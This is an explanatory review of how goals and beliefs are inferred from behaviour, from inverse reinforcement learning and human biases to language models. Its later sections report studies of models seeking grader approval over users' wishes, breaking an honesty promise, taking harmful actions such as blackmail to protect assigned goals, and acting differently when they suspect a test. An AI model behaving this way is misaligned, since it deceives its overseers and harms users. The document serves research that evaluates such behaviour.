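The proof shows that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one. The small difference may still matter, because the usual formal version of Occam's razor halves an explanation's prior probability for every extra bit. An explanation that is 20 bits longer than its rival starts at odds of about a million to one against. If the tempted saver were the simplest explanation of Dana's behaviour, 200 extra bits would be more than enough to dismiss the indifferent one.

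The argument therefore also requires that the explanations people find reasonable be more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are, and give three reasons. First, a reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, for example how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for wine or chocolate. Second, a reasonable explanation depends on judgements that vary between cultures and people. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting someone's goals from their behaviour, although people have argued about human rationality for thousands of years.

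Critics have answered that these considerations show only that a reasonable explanation is complex. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest description of it might use the person's real goals and way of planning. The degenerate explanations would then have to contain the reasonable one and add something to it. The reasonable explanation could be the shortest even though it also provides information about biases. Similarly, the rule "start at 7 and keep doubling" contains more information than a list of the first million numbers it produces, since it also determines what comes next, yet the rule is the shortest way to write the list.

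This answer shows that the conclusion is unproved, but it doesn't show that simplicity is enough. If simplicity were enough, there should be a fairly simple way to infer a person's biases from their behaviour, and nobody has found one. Even if someone found the shortest program that behaves like Dana, and it predicted her perfectly, it might have dozens of interacting parts, none of them labelled as a goal. Somebody would still have to decide which parts an assistant should serve and which it should correct.

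Another objection is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result would be false in a language that encoded the reasonable explanation as a single 0. They therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which instructions such as applying a planner to a reward are short, and they note that "reasonable" has no agreed definition here. In the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer objected that the draft set no upper limit on the length of these instructions and did not justify its assumption about complexity, but later found the explanation of that assumption convincing and raised the paper's score.

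The objection does show that the result depends on the language. But anyone who designed a language to give human goals short descriptions would be building their normative assumptions into it, so they would not be relying on simplicity alone.

### Learning how people go wrong

A more practical response is to learn people's errors from situations where their goals are known. Suppose Dana plays a game that pays her only for her final balance, yet she keeps buying tempting items. The observer can attribute the purchases to flawed planning and expect similar lapses in shoe shops. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores two approaches. One learns the planner from tasks with known rewards, and the other starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit the agent's behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, the paper concludes that learning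 biases this way has significant practical difficulties.

Neither approach contradicts the impossibility result, because each adds an assumption. Learning from the game assumes that Dana plans the same way when she shops as when she plays, and adjusting a rational planner assumes that she is not too far from rational. Both assumptions are plausible and much weaker than assuming that she never makes mistakes.

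Researchers can also model particular biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards, or relying on familiar routines, which can make a taxi driver's detours look like errors. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in experiments that a wrong behaviour model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

A bias that the observer understands can even be informative. In an example from *Human irrationality*, an agent has a large reward on one side and a small one on the other, with a hole nearby. A rational agent stays away from the hole whichever side has the larger reward, so its choice doesn't show which reward it prefers. An optimistic agent goes for the larger one. For example, if the rewards are 4 and 1, falling in gives −10 instead of the reward, and the risk of falling is 50%, then going for the larger reward has an expected value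 of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. An agent that believes the risk is only 10% expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6 from the larger reward and −0.1 from the smaller, so it goes for the larger, and an observer who knows it is optimistic can tell which reward it prefers.

### Which errors in the model are harmless

No observer will have a perfect model of how people plan. Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard behaviour models, the harm done by a small error depends on what the observer gets wrong.

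An error in the rationality parameter β does little harm. An observer who assumes half the true β will infer rewards twice as large but still rank all policies correctly. A wrong β changed the observer's confidence in the calculation with two listed destinations because the observer already knew the travel times and couldn't rescale them. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in β is the only kind that always leaves a Boltzmann-rational agent's full ranking of policies intact. The same is true of an error in the weight on randomness in the maximum entropy model.

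If the observer only needs to know which policy is best, the Boltzmann model works for a much wider range of agents. It gives the right answer for any agent that takes every action at least occasionally and the best action more often than any other. Suppose a driver has routes of 10, 20 and 30 minutes and wants only to save time. She takes the 10-minute route on 60% of days and the 20-minute route on 10%. On the other 30%, she follows the motorway signs without thinking and takes the 30-minute route. The model correctly identifies the 10-minute route as best, but wrongly ranks the 30-minute route above the 20-minute one.

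An observer who assumes the agent is optimal cannot explain any of its actions as errors. If the agent turns left 88% of the time, the observer must conclude that the agent considers the two directions equally good, since an optimal agent would never take the worse one.

Errors in the discount factor can be much more serious. Suppose the dog that leaves the hallway for the garden with probability 0.8 is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. If we assume a discount factor of 0.9, one reward function that fits its behaviour gives 100 for each step in the garden, −886.14 for squeezing through the flap and 0 for staying in the hallway. The garden is then worth 0.9 × 100 / 0.1 = 900, so going out is worth about 14. But if the dog's real discount factor is 0.89, the garden is worth only 809, and the same reward function makes going out worth −77. The inferred reward would then imply that the dog should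 stay inside, the opposite of what it usually does.

Skalse and Abate prove that under all three standard models, any error in the discount factor, however small, can have effects like this. On their scale, a distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. If the discount factor is wrong, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one can't be guaranteed to stay below any figure smaller than 0.5, where two rewards are almost unrelated. This matters because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is hard to work out afterwards which one an agent used.

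These are worst-case results, and the dog example needed large rewards that nearly cancel out. With smaller rewards, such as 2 per step for the garden and −4.14 for the flap, the dog would also go out with probability 0.8 at a discount factor of 0.9, and going out would still be best at 0.89. So an observer who excludes enormous hidden pleasures and pains will usually be safer. But the dog's behaviour doesn't rule them out, so excluding them is another assumption about what dogs are likely to want.

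Small errors in the transition probabilities can do similar damage. Suppose the observer thinks an action is equally likely to lead to either of two places. Rewards of 1,000 for reaching one and −1,000 for reaching the other would then cancel out and have no effect on behaviour. If the real chances are 51% and 49%, the same rewards give the action an expected value of 20.

The observer may also have a slightly inaccurate estimate of the agent's policy. An agent that chooses A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like one that does so 49.9% of the time, but the two have opposite preferences. It would take about a million observations to distinguish either agent from one with no preference. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behaviour model avoids this problem, but their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent to everything. They suggest excluding such agents, which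 seems reasonable when the agent clearly cares about something.

### Odd goals and false beliefs

The agent can also be wrong about the transition probabilities, so a choice that looks odd may be a sensible way to pursue an ordinary goal, given what the agent believes.

In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could have would beat hers, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want the money and think Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the one better hand. The two goals are opposites in this situation, but combined with these different beliefs, both lead her to call.

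Alice could think that she would probably lose only if she believed that Bob was at least 989 times as likely to play this way with the winning hand as without it. An observer who finds that belief absurd will conclude that she wants the money, but this conclusion assumes that she doesn't hold absurd beliefs. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would be a better test. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest examining how she reaches her decision, to see whether it depends on the cards or on Bob's manner. In a human, this would require knowing which brain activity represents the cards.

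An observer can use Bayes' rule to infer goals and beliefs together by listing the possible combinations. In the earlier junction example, left is the quicker way to A and right is the quicker way to B, with β = 1 and equal priors on the two goals. Suppose that, whatever its goal, the agent has a 20% chance of believing the left road is closed, in which case it will certainly turn right. The observer then sees the agent turn right.

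| Goal and belief | Prior | Chance of turning right | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left road open | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| A, left road closed | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| B, left road open | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 |
| B, left road closed | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.6, and the two for B add up to 0.452, so the probability of B is 0.75. If the observer had been sure that the agent thought the road was open, the probability of B would have been 0.88.

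More of the same behaviour makes the observer less certain of the goal. If the agent makes the trip ten times with the same goal and belief, and turns right every time, the probability of B falls to 0.68. An agent that was going to B and thought both roads were open would probably have turned left at least once, so ten right turns suggest that the agent thinks the left road is closed. In that case, turning right reveals nothing about where it is going. The observer could learn much more by letting the agent see that the left road is open and watching what it does next.

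*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a general formula for this calculation. It multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of each sequence of beliefs given the state of the world, and by the probability of the agent's actions given that goal and those beliefs. It then sums the results over the possible states of the world. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) uses a single model of this kind to infer what people want and what they believe about their physical and social surroundings.

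### What economists assume about beliefs

The table of goals and beliefs worked because it had only four rows. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews what happens when the observer has no such list. Without further restrictions, an agent's policy is not enough to determine its reward, its discount factor and its beliefs about the effects of its actions. With 100 states and 4 actions, a policy contains 300 independent numbers, but there are about 40,000 unknowns. Nearly all of them are beliefs, because for each action in each state, the agent may have any opinion about the chances of reaching each of the 100 states.

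Economists usually reduce the number of unknowns in three ways:

- **Rational expectations.** They assume that the agent's beliefs match the real probabilities, which they can estimate from data.
- **A known discount factor.** They often fix it in advance, although under rational expectations some restrictions on rewards make it possible to infer.
- **A known reward for one action in each state.** This fixes 100 of the 400 rewards and leaves 300, exactly as many as there are independent numbers in the policy.

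Together, these assumptions uniquely determine the remaining rewards. But the resulting model fits the agent's behaviour perfectly even if the assumptions are wrong, so a good fit is not evidence for them. Rawat and Rust point out that newer methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating probabilities, still depend on rational expectations. This assumption is easy to overlook because the researcher never has to write down the agent's beliefs.

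An observer who knows the agent's reward can instead infer its beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The researchers also placed some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, which let them infer how players thought serve direction affected their chances. They concluded that the players' imperfect choices came from distorted beliefs.

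The beliefs we infer depend on the reward we assume. Suppose a tennis player wins more points when she serves wide but usually serves down the middle. If she cares only about winning, she must be wrong about which serve works better. If she knows the real figures, she must have some other reason to serve down the middle, such as protecting a sore shoulder. In professional tennis, where winning is the obvious goal, a mistaken belief is the more plausible explanation. It would be less plausible in a friendly game, where she might be going easy on her opponent. Showing her the figures could help test whether she was mistaken, because she would then have a reason to serve wide more often.

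She might also know the figures, want to win and still fail to work out the best strategy. Rawat and Rust note that little work has addressed how to tell this failure apart from irrational beliefs.

### Recovering motivations from a short list

Researchers can check their inferences more easily when they assign the goals themselves. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, instructed a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play characters exploring a text-based dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations: wealth, safety, exploration or speed. It also had one of nine "belief systems" from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which combine a moral outlook (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). These belief systems are values, so the experiment doesn't test inferences about factual beliefs, such as whether an agent thinks a road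 is closed.

Starace and Soule trained neural networks to identify the profiles from over a million recorded steps in 10,338 games. The networks identified the motivation correctly 98–100% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For the belief systems, the best network was correct only 34.0% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The larger number of belief systems doesn't explain the gap, because the networks recovered 97% of the information needed to identify the motivation and only 16% of that needed to identify the belief system.

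Starace and Soule suggest that the same good deed can come from many values. A character may help a stranger because they feel compassion, because the rules require it, or because they want to keep good and evil in balance. Betrayal has fewer explanations. The network identified "chaotic evil" characters most reliably, at 59%, and "lawful neutral" ones least, at 23%.

The labels record what the researchers told the model to be, which may not be what governed its behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a chaotic evil character refuses to help a warden abuse prisoners and reports him to the authorities. The automatic scoring gave this 0.9 out of 1 for consistency with the character's profile. Some of the networks' errors may therefore come from characters that didn't have their assigned values.

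The near-perfect result for motivations also depended on conditions an observer outside the experiment would not have. The networks had learned from thousands of labelled games and only had to pick one of four very different motivations. The researchers designed many of the dungeon's objects to help tell these motivations apart. For instance, a heavy golden idol attracts a character seeking wealth and slows down one in a hurry. They also discarded games in which the character's behaviour did not match its profile closely enough. In the final version, the networks could read questions the characters asked, such as whether they could tell what a sceptre was worth, although motivations had been easy to identify even without these.

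The networks did much worse when other language models played the characters. Accuracy on motivations fell to between 59% and 64%, even though the four options were the same. Accuracy on belief systems fell to 11%, 16% and 22% for the three models. The 16% and 22% figures each come from about 1,080 games, enough to show that the networks did somewhat better than guessing, although Starace and Soule describe all three figures as chance level.

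Real agents can also have several motivations at once. If a character could divide its concern among the four motivations in steps of 10%, there would be 286 possible mixtures instead of four, and many neighbouring mixtures would lead to almost the same choices. The list would still omit any motivation the researchers hadn't thought of. *Who Knows What* (2026) describes Bayesian methods as a principled way to compare hypotheses about an agent's mind once someone has specified the relevant variables and how they depend on each other. Starace and Soule had specified most of this in advance for the dungeon. If an observer didn't know what the characters believed, even the golden idol would be ambiguous, because a character who wanted wealth but thought the idol was a fake would leave it behind, as would a character in a hurry.

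## Inferring the goals and priorities of language models

In some ways a language model is an ideal subject for goal inference. An observer can put it in the same situation many times, change one word of the prompt, or assign it a goal and see what it does. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and for some models the observer can directly read the probability of every possible next token. Learning as much about a mouse's policy would require watching it for a very long time.

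In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why inference is still hard. If we know two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We usually have a good idea of what an animal wants, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the second explanation looks more likely. We can run this test because we know that the dog wants to go out.

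Nobody knows which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model. Training adjusts the model to reduce its prediction errors, but that doesn't make reducing them its goal, just as natural selection shaped dogs without making them think about maximising their genetic fitness.

A model's beliefs are also much less stable than an animal's. Suppose an observer tells a model that it works for a bank, and the model then says something false to a customer. The model may be lying, it may have taken the prompt as an invitation to play a role, or the prompt may have changed its beliefs. Smith and colleagues point out that these explanations are hard to tell apart. With a person, we could look for actions that contradict their words, but a model that only converses has no actions apart from its words. Models that use tools give the observer more evidence, but their behaviour also has more possible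 explanations.

### Fitting a utility to forced choices

Most researchers start by having the model choose between pairs of options that set one value or outcome against another. They record what it picks and fit a ranking or a *utility*, a number for how much it favours each outcome. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each model which of two states of the world it would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, because a model may favour whichever comes first.

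They fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two means are 1 apart and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome with probability Φ(1/√2) = 0.76.

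The largest models were highly consistent. Their choices were cyclic in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes, whereas random choices would be cyclic in 25%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices better as models became more capable.

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental goals. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states, in which the starting state affected how likely the good ending was. In larger models, the utilities of the starting states came closer to the values an agent would calculate from the rewards of the final states. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. So the models' rankings reflect how likely each starting state is to lead to each ending. But a model that had only learned how people rate such situations would give the same rankings, because people also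 take consequences into account.

For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the utility of saving N people there. The best-known result from these curves is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a is the same for both countries, a ten-to-one rate means their values of b differ by a × ln 10, or about 2.3a.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected the forced choice was responsible. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle for every pair. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. They conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to how researchers ask.

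If GPT-4o valued all lives equally and used nationality only to break ties when it had to choose, that would reconcile the two results but not explain an exchange rate of ten to one, because it would always save ten people rather than one. The rate could still be an artefact of the fitted curves. The neutral answer is also a response to a particular question format, and the model may have learned to give it when asked about nationality. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference if asked outright. A direct test would offer unequal numbers of lives together with a neutral option. If the model still picked the smaller group, neither tie-breaking nor the fitted curves could explain its choice.

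Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions, and either reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of the full text of an answer. These changes often moved the responses by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human survey. Asking models to explain their reasoning before comparing two cover letters also changed which cultural values they favoured.

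### Whether the preferences motivate anything

Even a stable ranking might predict only how a model answers questions about its preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains (religions, animal species, countries and policies), and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking. Other language models judged the entries in pairs without seeing the prompts.

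Entries written for a high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could do better, since entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of the time against entries written without one. Entries also won 61.2% of the time when the model was told it was "world-class" instead of "skilled".

One possible explanation is that the low-ranked outcome still saved lives in three of the four domains, so a model that cared about saving lives had a reason to do its best either way. But Zhou and Ackerman also found that models wrote no better for a high-ranked outcome than for no outcome at all. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they didn't ignore the consequences entirely. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor.

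This is good evidence against treating a fitted utility as a general measure of a model's goals. But the ranking does predict a model's other choices better than it predicts effort. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### Priorities in dilemmas

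Dilemmas are closer to the situations in which people use these models. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,728 dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, producing 2,288 different values. The researchers grouped these by similarity of meaning into a hierarchy with four values at the top. Three models then chose between the options. Each top-level value's score was the share of conflicts in which the model chose it, averaged over the other three values. All three models favoured "Exploration & Growth" over "Benevolence & Connection".

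About 92.5% of the choices stayed the same when the researchers swapped the order of the options, so the order explains little of these results. A bigger problem is that the dilemmas differ in more than the values behind them. Someone who asks strangers whether to leave a friendship may already have good reason to leave. A model that gave sensible advice would then often favour growth, even if it didn't rank growth above connection in general. The hierarchy also doesn't show which goals serve which, because it groups values by similarity of meaning.

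*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' priorities in a questionnaire with those in dilemmas. It used ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including security, power, tradition and benevolence. In the questionnaire, ten models rated short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks everyone should have equal opportunities. The dilemmas set opposing values against each other in 1,440 questions. In one, a country wants to build a dam that would make it dominant in its region but ruin the rivers downstream. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed a value, from 1 to 6.

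Relative to the other values, tradition scored 0.78 points higher in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire, and benevolence 0.64 higher. Both rose in all ten models. Conformity fell by 0.99 and universalism (concern for all people and for nature) by 0.53. On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction on a given value, which is only somewhat more than the 6.2 expected if each direction were random, but the unanimous shifts are unlikely to be chance.

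When the prompt added urgency and forbade compromise, the priorities changed again, with security rising in all ten models and tradition, which had gained most in the ordinary dilemmas, falling in nine. An instruction to live by a single principle moved that principle to first place in all 20 tests on two models, even when it had started last. The models don't appear to rank the ten values in a fixed order, but they could still have a fixed goal of doing what the prompt asks, which ranks above all ten.

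The models were more stable when the researchers invited them to criticise a value. On average, all ten continued to support self-direction and universalism, but turned against power, hedonism and four other values. This shows which values the models approve of, which may differ from the ones they prioritise. Under pressure, the models gave self-direction less priority relative to other values, even though they defended it in principle.

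The choice of dilemmas also limits what the rankings mean. Security ranked first for GPT-5.2 and universalism second, but no dilemma made GPT-5.2 choose between them. The dilemmas set security against self-direction and stimulation, and universalism against power and achievement. The order of security and universalism therefore comes from comparing GPT-4o's scores across different dilemmas.

The priorities inferred from a model's answers also depend on how long the answers are. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas and ranked 301 values in two ways. They inferred the first ranking from the models' short decisions. For the second, they asked the models for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the most important first, and ranked each value by how early it appeared. The two rankings were only weakly correlated. Models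 that had gone through *alignment*, meaning further training to make them behave as people want, were somewhat more consistent.

Some of the disagreement may be noise. If half the variation in each ranking were random error, two measures of the same priorities would have a correlation of only 0.5. The two methods may also measure different things, because a good writer might open with the most persuasive argument rather than the one that matters most. But rankings from 5 arguments also agreed less well with those from 10 or 20 than the rankings from 10 and 20 did with each other, so an observer who wants to predict long answers should study long answers.

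### A goal against a harm

Researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour often give a model a goal and a situation in which it can protect that goal only by doing harm, such as blackmailing an executive. They already know the goal and want to find out how much harm the model will do for it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, asked whether two numbers, the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, could predict this. They studied one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 14 goals and 18 harms, which make 252 possible conflicts.

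1. They asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose, and fitted an importance score G to each goal.
2. They asked which of two harms was more severe, and fitted a severity score H to each harm.
3. They presented every conflict in a few lines and read the probabilities of the two answers, "do the harm" and "refuse". The logarithm of their ratio is the margin in favour of harm.
4. They predicted the margin as a constant plus a multiple of G minus a multiple of H.

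The prediction explained 55.8% of the variation in held-out conflicts, compared with 23.4% using the goal alone and 30.2% using the harm alone. It did almost as well for goals and harms that appeared in none of the conflicts used for fitting. It achieved these results even though the questions behind the scores never mentioned a goal and a harm together.

Adding an interaction between the two scores raised the figure only to 59.2%. If the model had an absolute rule against the worst harms, a goal's importance should matter less when the harm was severe. So in this format, the model seems to be trading goals off against harms. But a version that learned a separate effect for each goal and harm from the conflicts themselves explained 81.0%. Much of what affects the model's choices in a conflict is therefore specific to particular goals and harms, and doesn't show up when it compares goals with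 goals or harms with harms.

Jaipersaud and Creager then used 94 of the conflicts to see how the presentation changed the results.

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful action |
|---|---|
| Short story, choose one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Short story, describe the next action | 47.8% |
| Short story, choose a tool to use | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, facts and harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
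| Simulated mailbox, facts given but not what to do | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, model must find the facts | 2.8% |

The model went from refusing most of the time to doing harm most of the time when it had to answer with a tool instead of a label. Adding a story to the original short question had made it much less likely to choose harm. According to the fitted line, a conflict with a 99.9% probability of harm in the short version would have a 50% probability in the story. However, the conflicts in which the model was most likely to choose harm tended to be the same in both versions, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The order of the conflicts is therefore fairly stable, but the point at which the goal outweighs the harm depends heavily on the format.

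In the last row, the model did the harm in 2.8% of runs, refused in about 13%, and did neither in 84%. An evaluator who reported only the rate of harm might conclude that the model put avoiding harm first, when in most runs it never got as far as deciding.

In another test, researchers inserted a one-token answer into the model's response, and the model then chose a tool. Some of the inserted answers were ones it would hardly ever have given. The model took the harmful action 98% of the time after an answer in favour of harm, and 3% of the time after a refusal. This shows that the model acts in line with whatever answer precedes its choice, which would make its words and actions agree whether or not it had a preference beforehand. Their agreement is therefore not strong evidence that the answer reveals a preference that also governs action.

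### Inverse reinforcement learning on language models

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends IRL as a way to examine the rewards that models learn from human feedback, and cites work by Joselowitz and colleagues from the same year. The theory carries over easily to language models, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. An observer may be able to read the policy exactly, which removes the problem of scarce data but still leaves the reward underdetermined.

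In Cao and colleagues' formula, every reward that fits the model's behaviour is a multiple of the logarithm of each token's probability plus a difference between the values of states. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones and nothing after the last token counts, these differences add up over a whole answer to a number that depends only on the prompt. The answer's total reward is then that number plus a multiple of the logarithm of the answer's probability. An observer can therefore compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but can't infer how rewarding one prompt is compared with another.

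Differences in reward between answers to the same prompt are also hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 30% of the time. With a multiple of 1, the calculation assigns "Yes" log 2 ≈ 0.69 more reward than "Certainly". But the answers mean the same thing, and the model may just have learned that "Yes" is more common. The calculation treats every habit of wording like this as a preference.

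The observer also cannot vary the environment as freely as with the dog and its flap, because adding a token to a text always has the same effect. But when a model uses tools or talks to other agents, the observer can change what follows each action, so the methods that compare behaviour in several environments apply again.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) narrows the problem by restricting the preferences it can attribute to the model. It fits one utility function to choices from fifteen economic tests, including tests of social and environmental preferences. It assumes that the model chooses by a Boltzmann rule, with occasional random lapses. Each test is a single decision, so the results can't show how far ahead the model plans or how much it discounts the future. An observer would need to know both to predict its behaviour in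 a longer interaction.

### Comparing behaviour with published priorities

Some developers publish the priorities they want their models to have, so an observer can check an inferred ordering against them. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) checked five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, a detailed description of how its models should behave. The researchers wrote scenarios that forced a trade-off between two values, and other language models judged whether each answer complied. Violations were more common in scenarios where models disagreed with one another. In some scenarios, all five OpenAI models violated the spec.

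When the researchers read through the scenarios in which all five models failed, they often found that the published rules were ambiguous. If the rules don't settle which value comes first, there is no ordering for the models to violate, so these failures don't necessarily show that the models have priorities of their own. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that models trained on the same specification can still resolve a conflict differently when the specification is unclear.

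Even a clear violation of a specification would be hard to interpret. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes that a specification describes intended behaviour, and that outsiders don't know which version OpenAI used to train a given model. A mismatch may mean that training failed, or that the observer is judging the model by a later version than the one used to train it.

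Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing the priorities themselves. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) uses pairs of instructions that are identical except for one rule, which puts harmlessness above helpfulness in one version and below it in the other. The longest instructions have 26 clauses, including ten principles and twelve priority rules, and only the reversed rule differs within a pair. If a method for inferring priorities can't detect the reversal when the user's request is the same, there is little reason to trust it on a model whose priorities nobody knows. Detecting the reversal shows that a method can detect priorities set by a prompt, but those set by training may be harder to find.

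### Pleasing the grader or serving the user

Developers train many models by having an automated *grader* score their answers. A model whose goal is a high score will behave identically to one whose goal is to do what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Ordinary training behaviour therefore can't be used to determine which of the two goals a model has.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes about the grader. This method could test, for example, whether a model follows the grader or its users when it writes code.

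1. They generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and transcripts about a world in which the grader rewards one harmless coding style and users prefer the opposite one.
2. They train a copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
3. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

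If the first copy uses the style more often than the second, the model gives priority to what the grader wants. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show an AI acting on it, because the model could imitate such an example.

The researchers first tried documents about one party at a time, but the model inferred what the other parties would want. For example, a version trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law. The improved method prevents this by putting two parties in direct conflict. To test it, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three.

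They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, leadership and EU law. Results changed little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

In a test of honesty, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. When the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, a late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences swapped, it did so 9% of the time. In the same two conditions, an early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The gap between the conditions grew from 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale the researchers use for their coding comparisons.

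This is much better evidence of a priority than a fitted ranking of dilemmas, because the researchers changed the one belief that should matter and the behaviour changed with it. But Smith and colleagues warn that training a model on fictional documents doesn't guarantee that it believes them, and Højmark and colleagues report that in some environments their models seldom recalled the new information. A small gap may therefore mean only that the model didn't adopt the belief. A large gap is harder to dismiss, although something in the documents may have made one party seem more important. And since the snapshots had received no safety training, the figures may not apply to the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

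The method also leaves open why a model follows the grader. Approval may be its final goal, or it may seek approval to avoid being modified, so that it can pursue another goal later. To distinguish these explanations, an observer would have to break the link between approval and modification, as in the maze where a key no longer had a door to open. A model that believed the grader could no longer affect its future would have no instrumental reason to seek approval.

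### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may do what it thinks the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues implanted beliefs through training partly because a capable model might recognise a grader preference stated in the prompt as part of a test. In their examples, one model chose the users' side because it expected graders to reward that, and another took the stated grader preference to be a trap. GPT-5.5 also treated the conflict between users' and graders' preferences as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted. An observer who counted these answers would have recorded the models as putting users first, even though at least one was trying to please a grader.

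Even a moderate difference between tests and ordinary use can badly distort the result. Suppose a model never does harm when it suspects a test and does so 20% of the time otherwise. If it is suspicious in 90% of test runs, the observer will measure a rate of 0.1 × 20% = 2%. If it is suspicious in only 5% of real conversations, the true rate will be 19%. Running the test another ten thousand times would make the 2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 19%.

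Looking only at runs in which the model expresses no suspicion may not solve the problem, because the situations in those runs may differ in other ways, such as having lower stakes. The model may also be suspicious without saying so. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took an action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so at least some of those actions came without any such reasoning in the transcript.

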